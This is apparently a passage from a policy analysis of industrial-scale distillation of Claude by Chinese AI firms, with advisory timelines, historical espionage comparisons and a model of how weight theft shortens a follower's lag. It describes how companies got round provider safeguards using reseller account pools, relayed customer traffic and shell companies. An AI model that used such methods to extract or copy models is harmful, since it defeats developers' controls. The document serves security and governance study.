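| September | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| September | SenseTime and MiniMax | not given | not given |

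The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Together they imply a total of between 151 and 180 million exchanges from late April to July. The June count averages about 640,000 a day. If it included every exchange up to 5 June, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million, but Anthropic may also have found accounts over the summer that it had missed in June.

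DeepSeek's count rose even more sharply, from 150,000 in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Lambert relied on the February count in judging that Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, so that judgement is weak evidence about models DeepSeek trained after July.

These counts miss some of the data that followers obtained. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors, who had logged them when people used Claude through intermediaries. Those exchanges look like ordinary use in Anthropic's records. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller of US models, to harvest the users' exchanges.

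Some of the exchange counts are too high as a measure of training data. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic knows that Moonshot saved some of these exchanges, but not whether it saved all of them. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean transcripts it had already collected, so the same material could pass through Claude more than once.

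The amount of distillation by each company is less certain than the total. Followers reach Claude through resellers that run large pools of fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SCSP adds that using such a reseller doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

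### From queries to a better model

Query logs normally don't show what a company does with the answers, but several of these companies also used Claude for engineering work, so Anthropic could see some of what they did next. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu AI used Claude to score and filter training data. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for three versions of its Qwen model, 3.5 to 3.7. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account, but it is specific and makes it hard to argue that the companies were merely testing a competitor's product.

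We can only infer how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But it gives no figures, and an experiment on Anthropic's student models can't measure what Qwen gained. Alibaba's student may have started out stronger or weaker, and reinforcement learning might have produced the same skills later anyway.

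Anthropic also reports finding that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about either subject. If so, this would matter more for a threshold, because a developer could see only coding requests in its records while a follower moved towards a dangerous capability. Kimi K3's poor results at hacking suggest that the effect is limited, at least for long attacks, although nobody knows how much of its training used Claude.

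### What the intelligence agencies add

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of industrial-scale distillation, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3.

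The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and list the US models each company used. According to the summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory says Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

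An intelligence agency can combine several companies' records with intercepted messages and informants, so it may know things that no single developer does. But readers of the advisory can't tell which kind of source supports which claim, and the agencies give no count for any company. The agencies also conclude, from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Like CNAS's similar argument, this shows how much effort the companies put into distillation, but not how much they gained from it.

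Anthropic published its September report two days after the advisory, and five companies appear in both. This overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent lists would be, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them. But only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

### How the companies and Beijing replied

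The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded when it published, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang wrote about the June letter. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation a symptom of "technological hegemony anxiety" and said distillation is widely used.

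China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusation about Kimi K3 in a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

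Much of this concerns whether distillation is wrong, which doesn't affect the size of the gap. Neither does the point, made by researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The outright denials do concern the facts, but a government would probably issue them whether or not they were true. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute too, but its account is more persuasive because it gives dates, numbers and methods that other US developers and cloud companies could contradict from their own records.

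Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more useful reply, with an argument anyone can check. He pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

### Whether Fable 5 could have taught Kimi K3

A student model can't learn from a teacher that nobody can query yet, so comparing release dates is an easy way to test any claim about distillation without access to either company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for Fable 5. CSET and the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) both put Kimi K3's release on 16 July, a day later than Xian did.

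| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model for all users |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

Xian left out the three days in June. Moonshot had 37 days from 9 June, and Fable 5 was available for about 18 of them.

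Three days could have been long enough to collect useful data. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July average 250,000 a day. If it had sent all of that traffic to Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June, it would have collected about 750,000 exchanges, close to the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. It would then have had almost five weeks to use them. But if a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI allows, Moonshot must have finished most of Kimi K3's training before Anthropic released Fable 5. Lambert therefore seems right that Fable 5 probably had no real impact, although the dates don't rule out the agencies' narrower claim that Moonshot extracted the data and trained on it.

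Anthropic's own report gives a stronger reason for doubt. The company found only one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable 5 that the report describes was by Zhipu AI, which gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. According to Anthropic's records, Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, a less capable family of Claude models. The agencies may have evidence from elsewhere, such as a reseller's records, but Anthropic published its detailed account two days after the advisory and did not report the alleged copying.

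Opus is a much more plausible teacher for Kimi K3. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot in February, nearly five months before the release, and the later campaign began by May. So Kimi K3 may well have learned from Claude, even if the official claim is wrong about which Claude model. Which model it was matters for forecasting, because if Moonshot had absorbed Fable 5 in five weeks, an analyst would have to assume that distillation can close a gap almost as fast as theft.

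### Whether the listed teachers could have taught DeepSeek

The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the 12 came out after that. But the company kept updating both models, so a fair test should check whether each teacher could have helped with any later version. The table allows at least a month between a teacher's release and the student's, which is a fast turnaround for distillation.

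| Teacher | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, experimental version (September 2025) |
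| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. They may mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025 and could have helped with the May update. The first may instead be GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024 and could have helped with the original V3.

Every teacher on the list could therefore have trained some version of V3 or R1, but only if the campaign ran until late 2025. The agencies say it ended in "mid-2025", before Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out. They probably used V3 and R1 as names for whole families of models and merged findings from different periods. The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, among the teachers for M2, which MiniMax released in October. That is possible only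 if the agencies mean a later version of M2.

The original R1 matters most for measuring the gap because it brought China to within about three ECI points of the United States. Of the teachers on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available before it, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was also available, and DeepSeek may have used it, but the agencies don't list it. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek distilled US models during 2025 much better than the claim that distillation produced the breakthrough of January 2025. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes distilled data, but that figure comes from the report on the original V3, and most of the listed teachers became available too late to be used for that model.

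These mistakes suggest that an analyst should check each specific claim in the advisory before changing a forecast, but they are no reason to dismiss the advisory.

### What the student model can reveal

Some evidence comes from the follower's model. Answers from Chinese models sometimes identify the model as Claude. Lambert's explanation is that a model trained to predict text picks up phrases that recur in its teacher's answers, and that it would probably not pick up this one without the teacher's reasoning. Such an answer is a fair sign that the model's training data included text from Claude. It doesn't show how much text there was, whether the developer collected it deliberately, or whether it improved the model. A developer that gathers web pages will also gather some of the chatbot answers that people post online.

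A simpler explanation in some cases is that the user really was talking to Claude. Anthropic caught both Moonshot and DeepSeek passing customers' requests to Claude, and DeepSeek chose customers who used certain coding tools. A tester who used either company's own service could have recorded Claude's habits, and even its scores, as those of the Chinese model. Both companies publish their weights, so testers can avoid this by downloading the model and running it on separate hardware.

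Testers can also look for similarities in style, steps of argument, or unusual mistakes. Unusual mistakes are the most informative, because two good models will often give the same correct answer for unrelated reasons. A tester should compare the suspect with several possible teachers and with older models that can't have learned from any of them. Otherwise, similarities that come from training on the same public text can look like copying.

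Even a strong match may not identify the immediate teacher. Fortune (2026) reported that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released in July. If Kimi K2.5 had picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could show them even if Thinking Machines never distilled Claude.

A leader could make the evidence much stronger by planting a harmless invented detail in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, much as mapmakers used to add invented streets to catch copyists. If the detail appeared only in those answers and a rival's model later repeated it, coincidence would be very unlikely. The agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, although their aim is to make the data less useful. They also warn that Chinese developers check the quality of the data they collect to spot such measures, so the developers might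 remove a planted detail.

Published research is the most direct evidence of distillation. In some of the documents that Reuters reviewed, Chinese researchers wrote that they had trained models on answers from o1. Such a paper shows that the answers were collected and used for training, and it may also report how much the model improved. But most of those projects were small. A company has little reason to publish the same details about its best model, especially if it broke a rival's rules to get the data, so a technical report that doesn't mention a US teacher model is very weak evidence that none was used.

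A sudden rise in scores is the weakest evidence of distillation because it has many other possible causes, but the pattern of scores can help rule out theft. Kimi K3 was much better at building web pages than at hacking, which distillation or training aimed at particular skills could explain. A stolen copy of Fable 5 would not be so uneven, since it would have the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 once a thief had removed its safeguards.

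If a follower published the weights of a stolen model, the leader could confirm the theft by comparing them with its own. Retraining usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, whereas a distilled model has its own weights and often a different architecture. Third parties couldn't make the comparison because they don't have the leader's weights.

### Who knows what afterwards

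The leader, the follower and everyone else end up with very different information, and the difference is greater after a theft.

| | After a distillation campaign | After a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Sees the queries it manages to attribute, but not the gain | May find traces of the copying, perhaps much later, but can't see the copy in use |
| The follower | Knows what it collected and can measure what it gained | Has the model and can test everything it does |
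| Third parties | Have the leader's disclosures and can test the student once it is released | Usually know nothing unless one side or an intelligence agency reveals the theft |

Distillation exposes the follower to detection because every query runs on the leader's system. A campaign takes millions of queries, and the follower has to send more each time the leader releases a better model. The press reported Anthropic's letter about Alibaba within three weeks of the last exchange included in the letter's count. The follower still knows more than the leader about the result, because it has the base model and data needed for the paired experiment, which outsiders can't run.

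A thief needs to copy the weights only once. The leader could miss the theft or discover it long afterwards, as Google did with the documents Linwei Ding copied. Even if the leader detects the copying, it may not know who has the file or whether the file is complete, and it can't tell whether the thief has managed to run the model.

If the thief stole an internal model, it can measure how far its own work is behind the leader's best, which nobody else knows. It may not know whether the leader has noticed the theft.

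That knowledge may not spread far on the thief's side either. An intelligence service could steal the weights and give them to a military laboratory without telling the country's AI companies. Those companies would keep distilling and releasing models as before, and would be sincere if they denied stealing anything.

If the laboratory uses the model only in secret, outsiders have none of the kinds of evidence they have used to identify distillation. The laboratory sends no queries to the leader, so there are no account records. It publishes no papers and releases no model for anyone to test, and the country's public scores don't change. It also doesn't need a conspicuous building, because an installation for a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 64 chips.

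The two known leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, became known because someone put the weights online. A state that wanted an advantage would keep stolen weights secret, so a lack of public evidence should only slightly lower an analyst's estimate of the likelihood of theft.

The remaining evidence would come from the leader's security logs, intelligence about the thief, or what the thief did with the model. For example, attackers might begin using far more unknown software flaws than usual, but that has more and more other explanations as capable models spread. A fall in distillation traffic would be just as ambiguous. A follower with the leader's weights no longer needs to send queries but might continue as cover, and traffic also falls when the leader's defences improve or the follower finds a better reseller.

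Timing could expose a thief that used a stolen model to train a public one. The public model would look like a product of ordinary distillation in most tests. But if a follower's model had distinctive traits of a US model that no outsider could yet query, the follower must have had access before the public did, through theft, a leak or an insider. Nobody has presented evidence of this for Kimi K3, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Only the leader's own staff can run this test, because it requires comparing rivals' new releases with the leader's unreleased models.

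## Comparing with past thefts of military technology

Outsiders have not yet seen what a state gains by stealing a frontier model, so the estimate that a theft could cut a seven-month lag to one month depends on reasoning about how models work. Past thefts of military technology offer a way to check that estimate against history. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and Chinese hackers stole data on US stealth fighters between 2007 and 2011. Both thefts helped, but neither closed most of the gap immediately.

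### What the atomic spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the US atomic bomb. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from the laboratory, names Theodore Hall and David Greenglass as spies there too. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it sustains a runaway chain reaction. They also passed on information about enriching uranium. The bomb the Soviets tested on 29 August 1949 closely followed the stolen design.

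Security officers at Los Alamos listened to the laboratory's phone calls and read its mail, but they caught none of the spies there. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that nobody would have mentioned spies at Los Alamos for the first five years of the atomic age. This is another reason to take little comfort from the lack of known weight thefts.

History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviets between six months and two years. Burr (2009), citing the historian David Holloway, puts the saving from all Soviet atomic spying at a year or two. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information explained the success of the Soviet bomb programme. The programme's scientists responded by publishing the secret record. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had to solve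 many problems themselves.

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union did. On these estimates, the Soviet lag would have been 55 to 73 months without the spies, so espionage shortened it by 11% to 33%.

The Soviets spent much of the remaining time on materials and industrial plant. Ord (2022) lists acquiring the plutonium as a separate requirement from the idea for the bomb. The Soviets had to find uranium, obtain pure graphite and build a reactor. The United States had ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2%, so each ton of uranium took 50 to 100 tons of ore instead of two or less. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) concluded that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. Stolen documents could not have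 eliminated those ten months of production. Burr adds that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

According to History Today, the time saved was insignificant in a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. But it may have mattered a great deal in 1950. Burr reports that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. The invasion began that June, and if the spies saved the Soviets at least a year, they would not have tested a bomb by then without the spies' help.

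### Why the CIA expected the bomb in 1953

In October 1946, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the agency's later estimates were more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Its analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate in a paper of 20 September 1949, 22 days after the first Soviet test and three days before President Truman announced it.

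The CIA already had evidence of the test by then. Its *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, described radioactive air samples from the North Pacific and listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes. Burr attributes the later paper to analysts who had little contact with scientific intelligence work.

The CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, was 46 months too late. Without the six months to two years that espionage saved, the Soviets would have tested between early 1950 and August 1951, still 22 to 40 months before that date. Overlooking espionage therefore explains between an eighth and a half of the error. It could explain all of the error in the CIA's earliest possible date, which was ten months late. The CIA's director preferred to compare the test with the earliest date, telling Congress that the agency had been wrong by "a few months".

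The analysts had considered espionage but thought the shortage of high-grade uranium cancelled out any benefit. Steury finds that they still saw no benefit in July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs. They were confident of the shortage because of pre-war geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

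The CIA also had good evidence that its uranium figures were too low. In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his intelligence section had been waiting for such a lead, because very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. CIA analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors, then decided that the programme must be going badly because the Soviets did not have enough uranium for the reactors.

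Another possible cause was the use of Western experience as a timetable, which the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) describes as unavoidable. The dates suggest it was a good guide, though Steury thinks it was a poor one. In June 1947, the analysts' worst case was that the Soviets had just reached the stage the United States reached in December 1942, when it started its first reactor. The United States tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the same pace would have given the Soviets one in January 1950. The Soviets had actually started their first reactor in December 1946, and they tested a bomb 32 months later. The worst case was wrong by only about five months, but the CIA moved away from it because it expected shortages and export controls to slow the Soviets down.

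The analysts also followed the wrong type of reactor. The Soviets had chosen graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. But a declassified State Department note on the July 1949 estimate cites definite proof of a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use in place of graphite. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, the reasoning went, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note's author accepted that a graphite reactor was possible, but had not heard even a rumour of suitable Soviet graphite.

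Most of the error probably came from overestimating the Soviet uranium shortage. Someone who argues that the theft of a model matters less because the follower is short of chips is reasoning similarly, and needs a more accurate estimate of the follower's chip supply than the CIA had of the Soviet uranium supply.

### Why stolen designs have become harder to use

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying advanced weapons is much harder than it was a century ago. An imitator needs what they call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, factories and skilled workers required to use foreign designs. It also needs the innovator's know-how. Modern weapons are so complex that much of this know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a spy or defector could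 provide only a fraction of what they know.

The first case is the battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906 and which made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and limited access to British technology, but it matched the design within three to five years because it could adapt its existing steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

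China had far more help in copying the F-22, the US stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters, and it obtained an earlier US stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Its own fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after the project began, and the F-22 had taken about as long. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear, had weaker engines and still had problems with its flight software. It cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, which is 16% to 30% less than the F-22's $143 million, although Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14% to 20%.

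Some of their smaller cases show specifically what was missing. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States had trouble remaking a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. The effort took ten years and more than $90 million.

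Political scientists have been the main critics. Their most common objection, Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, is that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. He replied that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. The article criticises Michael Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*.

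Robert Farley objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answer that being second may be worth little when a fighter has to hide from the best radar, because a few loose fasteners can make it visible. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), however, attributes most of China's current military capability to absorbing foreign technology, though it accepts that advanced technologies are difficult to copy. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official quoted in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), said that espionage had made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise be.

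These views are compatible, because Anderson compares the J-20 with what China could have built alone and Gilli and Gilli compare it with the F-22. For AI, the right comparison depends on whether a model matters once it reaches a certain capability or only if it keeps up with the leader's. The first Soviet bomb did not have to be better than an American one to change the balance of power. A stolen model that can find serious software flaws is likewise dangerous even if the leader has a better one. But it may be much less useful if the leader is using its newer model to defend the same software.

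### How weights differ from a design

The stolen data on US fighters took up about 35 times as much space as Kimi K3's weights do at four bits per weight, but China still had to design and build an aircraft. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it exactly. The developer used tacit know-how to train the model, and the thief gets the results without having to understand them.

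| | Atomic bomb | Stealth fighter | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief takes | Designs and methods | Designs and technical data | The trained model |
| What it still has to make | Plutonium and the bomb | Engines, software and the aircraft | Software to run the model, unless it steals that too |
| Time from theft to first use | About four years | Six to ten years | Probably weeks to months |

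A working example of a weapon is much less useful to a thief than a file of weights, because the thief can't copy it like a file. China bought a Russian carrier fighter from Ukraine and built its own version, the J-15. Gilli and Gilli report that the J-15's weak engines let it take off from a carrier with only half its fuel or four missiles. Small mistakes are also less serious with a model. A slightly wrong setup makes the model's answers worse, whereas a small error in flight software can destroy the aircraft.

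Like fissile material, compute is something a thief needs but doesn't get with the design, and governments can restrict it. Western countries controlled exports of equipment for producing uranium in the late 1940s, much as the United States controls chips now. But a bomb uses up its plutonium, while the same chips can run a model indefinitely. A follower that already develops AI also has enough chips to run a first copy, whereas the Soviets had to build an industry before they could use the bomb design.

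A stolen model would also be harder to notice, because running one produces no signal comparable to the radioactive particles from a nuclear test. US aircraft detected the Soviet test from such particles within five days, although the Soviets had hoped to keep it secret.

Other features would make the effect of stealing a model less sudden. A thief short of chips could have a first copy long before it had enough copies to automate research, just as the Soviets had a bomb years before they had many. The thief would also have to fit the model into its organisations. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) describes a report in which US Air Force analysts argue that China has overrated the technology in stealth aircraft and underrated how the United States combines them with its other forces. Gilli and Gilli expected militaries to have the same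 difficulty with AI.

Theft also adds less new information than it did in the 1940s. Steury thinks the Soviets gained an incalculable advantage from knowing for certain that a bomb could work. AI followers get much of that advantage whenever a leader releases a model or publishes its results. Stealing an unreleased model is an exception, because the thief may learn that something is possible before anyone else outside the company.

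### What the comparison does to the estimates

If stolen weights helped a follower as much as stolen bomb designs helped the Soviets, a seven-month lag would fall by 11% to 33%, to between 4.7 and 6.2 months. This underestimates the effect of stealing weights, because the Soviets spent most of their time on work that a thief with a trained model can skip. The same range is a reasonable first guess for a theft of algorithmic insights, since the follower still has to train a model with its own compute.

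The figure of about five months for distillation also looks plausible compared with the Soviet case. It would shrink a lag of 12 months to seven, a cut of 42%. That is somewhat more than the spies achieved, but a student model learns from a finished model's answers, which are more useful than a description of how to build one.

The fighter cases are more relevant to what happens after a weight theft. China assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence and then began making its own version. At one point the Chinese version's engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. In 2016 China bought 24 newer Russian fighters from the same family. A rival that steals weights could have the same trouble building a successor to a model it did not train.

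But an AI follower has much more absorptive capacity than China's aircraft industry had in the 1990s, when its experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A follower seven months behind already trains its own models, and uses the same kinds of chips and engineers for commercial and military work. In that respect it is more like Germany when it copied the *Dreadnought*. So the earlier assumption that a thief would progress at half the leader's pace is still defensible for a strong follower. A thief without a frontier developer of its own would probably be much slower, and might never improve the stolen model.

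## Combining the estimates into a distance from a threshold

A follower's distance from a threshold depends on when the leader gets there, how far the follower usually trails, and whether a theft lets it skip part of the wait. The calculations below put these on one timeline, and all their inputs are illustrative. The starting values are an ordinary lag of seven months, a conversion time of one month, and a 20% chance each year that this particular follower steals the leader's best model. That 20% is high for a single follower, since it was the middle estimate for theft by anyone.

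### Why one average misleads

The crudest way to combine the numbers is to give the follower a 20% chance of being one month behind and an 80% chance of being seven months behind. The average gap is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7, or 5.8 months, although the gap isn't 5.8 months in either case.

Suppose the leader wants to spend three months testing a dangerous model before relying on it. There is a one-in-five chance that the follower catches up two months before the tests end, and a four-in-five chance that the leader finishes with four months to spare. The average lag of 5.8 months would leave a margin of almost three months. A plan based on that margin would usually be too cautious, but it would be far too relaxed if the follower caught up early. An analyst should therefore report the two cases separately.

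Even two separate cases are too crude, because they treat every theft during the year as equally useful. A copy stolen long before the leader reaches the threshold may be too outdated to help, and one stolen long afterwards arrives when the follower no longer needs it.

### When the follower crosses

Let the leader cross the threshold at date $X$, meaning that it first has a model with the dangerous capability, whether or not it releases that model. Let $L$ be the ordinary lag, $c$ the conversion time, and $\tau$ the date on which the follower first steals a model that is past the threshold. The follower crosses at whichever date comes first:

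$$\text{follower's crossing} = \min(X + L,\; \tau + c)$$

With a lag of seven months and a conversion time of one, a theft brings the follower's date forward only if it happens within six months of the leader's crossing. If the yearly chance of theft $p$ is constant, the chance of a theft in that window is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{(L - c)/12} = 1 - 0.8^{0.5} \approx 11\%$$

A 20% yearly risk of theft therefore becomes an 11% chance that theft changes the date the follower crosses the threshold. When it does, the follower crosses just under four months after the leader on average, because the theft could come at any point in the six months. The one-month lag in the crude version would require a theft on the first day.

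The yearly risk of theft may rise once a model passes the threshold, because it is then a more valuable target. If the yearly chance rose to 60%, the chance of a theft in the six-month window would be 1 − 0.4^0.5, or about 37%.

| Time since the leader crossed | Chance that the follower has crossed, at 20% a year | At 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% |
| 2 months | 2% | 7% |
| 4 months | 5% | 20% |
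| 6 months | 9% | 32% |
| Just before 7 months | 11% | 37% |
| 7 months | 100% | 100% |

The jump to 100% is artificial, because in reality the ordinary lag is uncertain too. Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 range from four to 14 months, and a fuller version of the model would spread the jump over a similar range.

### Thefts before the leader crosses

The calculation so far ignores models stolen just short of the threshold, which a follower could improve until they cross it. Suppose the theft happens $s$ months before the leader crosses. The follower spends $c$ months on conversion, then has to make $s$ months' worth of the leader's progress at a fraction $f$ of the leader's pace. It crosses

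$$c + s\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

months after the leader. At half the leader's pace, this is $1 + s$ months. A model stolen two months early gets the follower across three months after the leader, and one stolen six months early gets it there after seven months, which is no better than the ordinary lag.

If the thief advances at half the leader's pace, the window opens six months before the leader crosses the threshold and closes six months after. The chance of a theft in those 12 months is 20%, nearly double the earlier figure. At a tenth of the leader's pace, the window opens less than three weeks before the crossing, and the chance of a theft during the window is 12%. At three quarters of the leader's pace, it opens 18 months before, and the chance is 36%.

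The thief's pace therefore matters more than it seemed to when only finished models counted. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) offers a way to estimate it from compute. A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that its research is about 1.9 times as fast as a result when both have equally capable models. The Chinese company would then progress at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the US company's pace. That is close to the 50% assumed here, although Parrack's conversion from compute to speed is a rough guess.

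*AI 2027* implies a faster pace for the thief. Its Chinese project is six months behind before it steals a model in February 2027, and two months behind by that August. If the project had the stolen model running a month after the theft and was then one month behind, its lag grew by one month over the next five, so it was progressing at about 80% of the leader's pace. This is partly because, in the scenario, China has put 40% of its AI compute into one site by the time of the theft.

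### Whether the thief can arrive first

A follower can't steal a model past the threshold until the leader has one, and it then needs the conversion time to set the model up. If it steals an earlier model and progresses no faster than the leader, the formula above still gives a date at least one conversion time after the leader's. Under these assumptions, theft can shorten a follower's lag but can't put it ahead of the leader.

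Every follower's distance from the threshold depends on the leader's. Suppose the leader has a 25% chance of crossing in six months, a 50% chance of crossing in 12, and a 25% chance of crossing in 24. Without theft, the follower has no chance of crossing within a year, because its earliest date is month 13. A 20% yearly risk of theft raises that chance to about 2%, counting only thefts of models past the threshold. If the leader's dates were all three months earlier, the chance would be 27%. Using only three possible dates exaggerates the jump, but a modest error in the leader's date can still shift the follower's date more than theft does.

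A pause by the leader can change which developer crosses the threshold first, as an earlier example showed. If the leader stops one month short of the threshold and the follower steals its model that day, the follower crosses three months later. It needs one month for setup and two months to make the last month of progress at half the leader's pace. The break-even pause is therefore two months, compared with seven without a theft.

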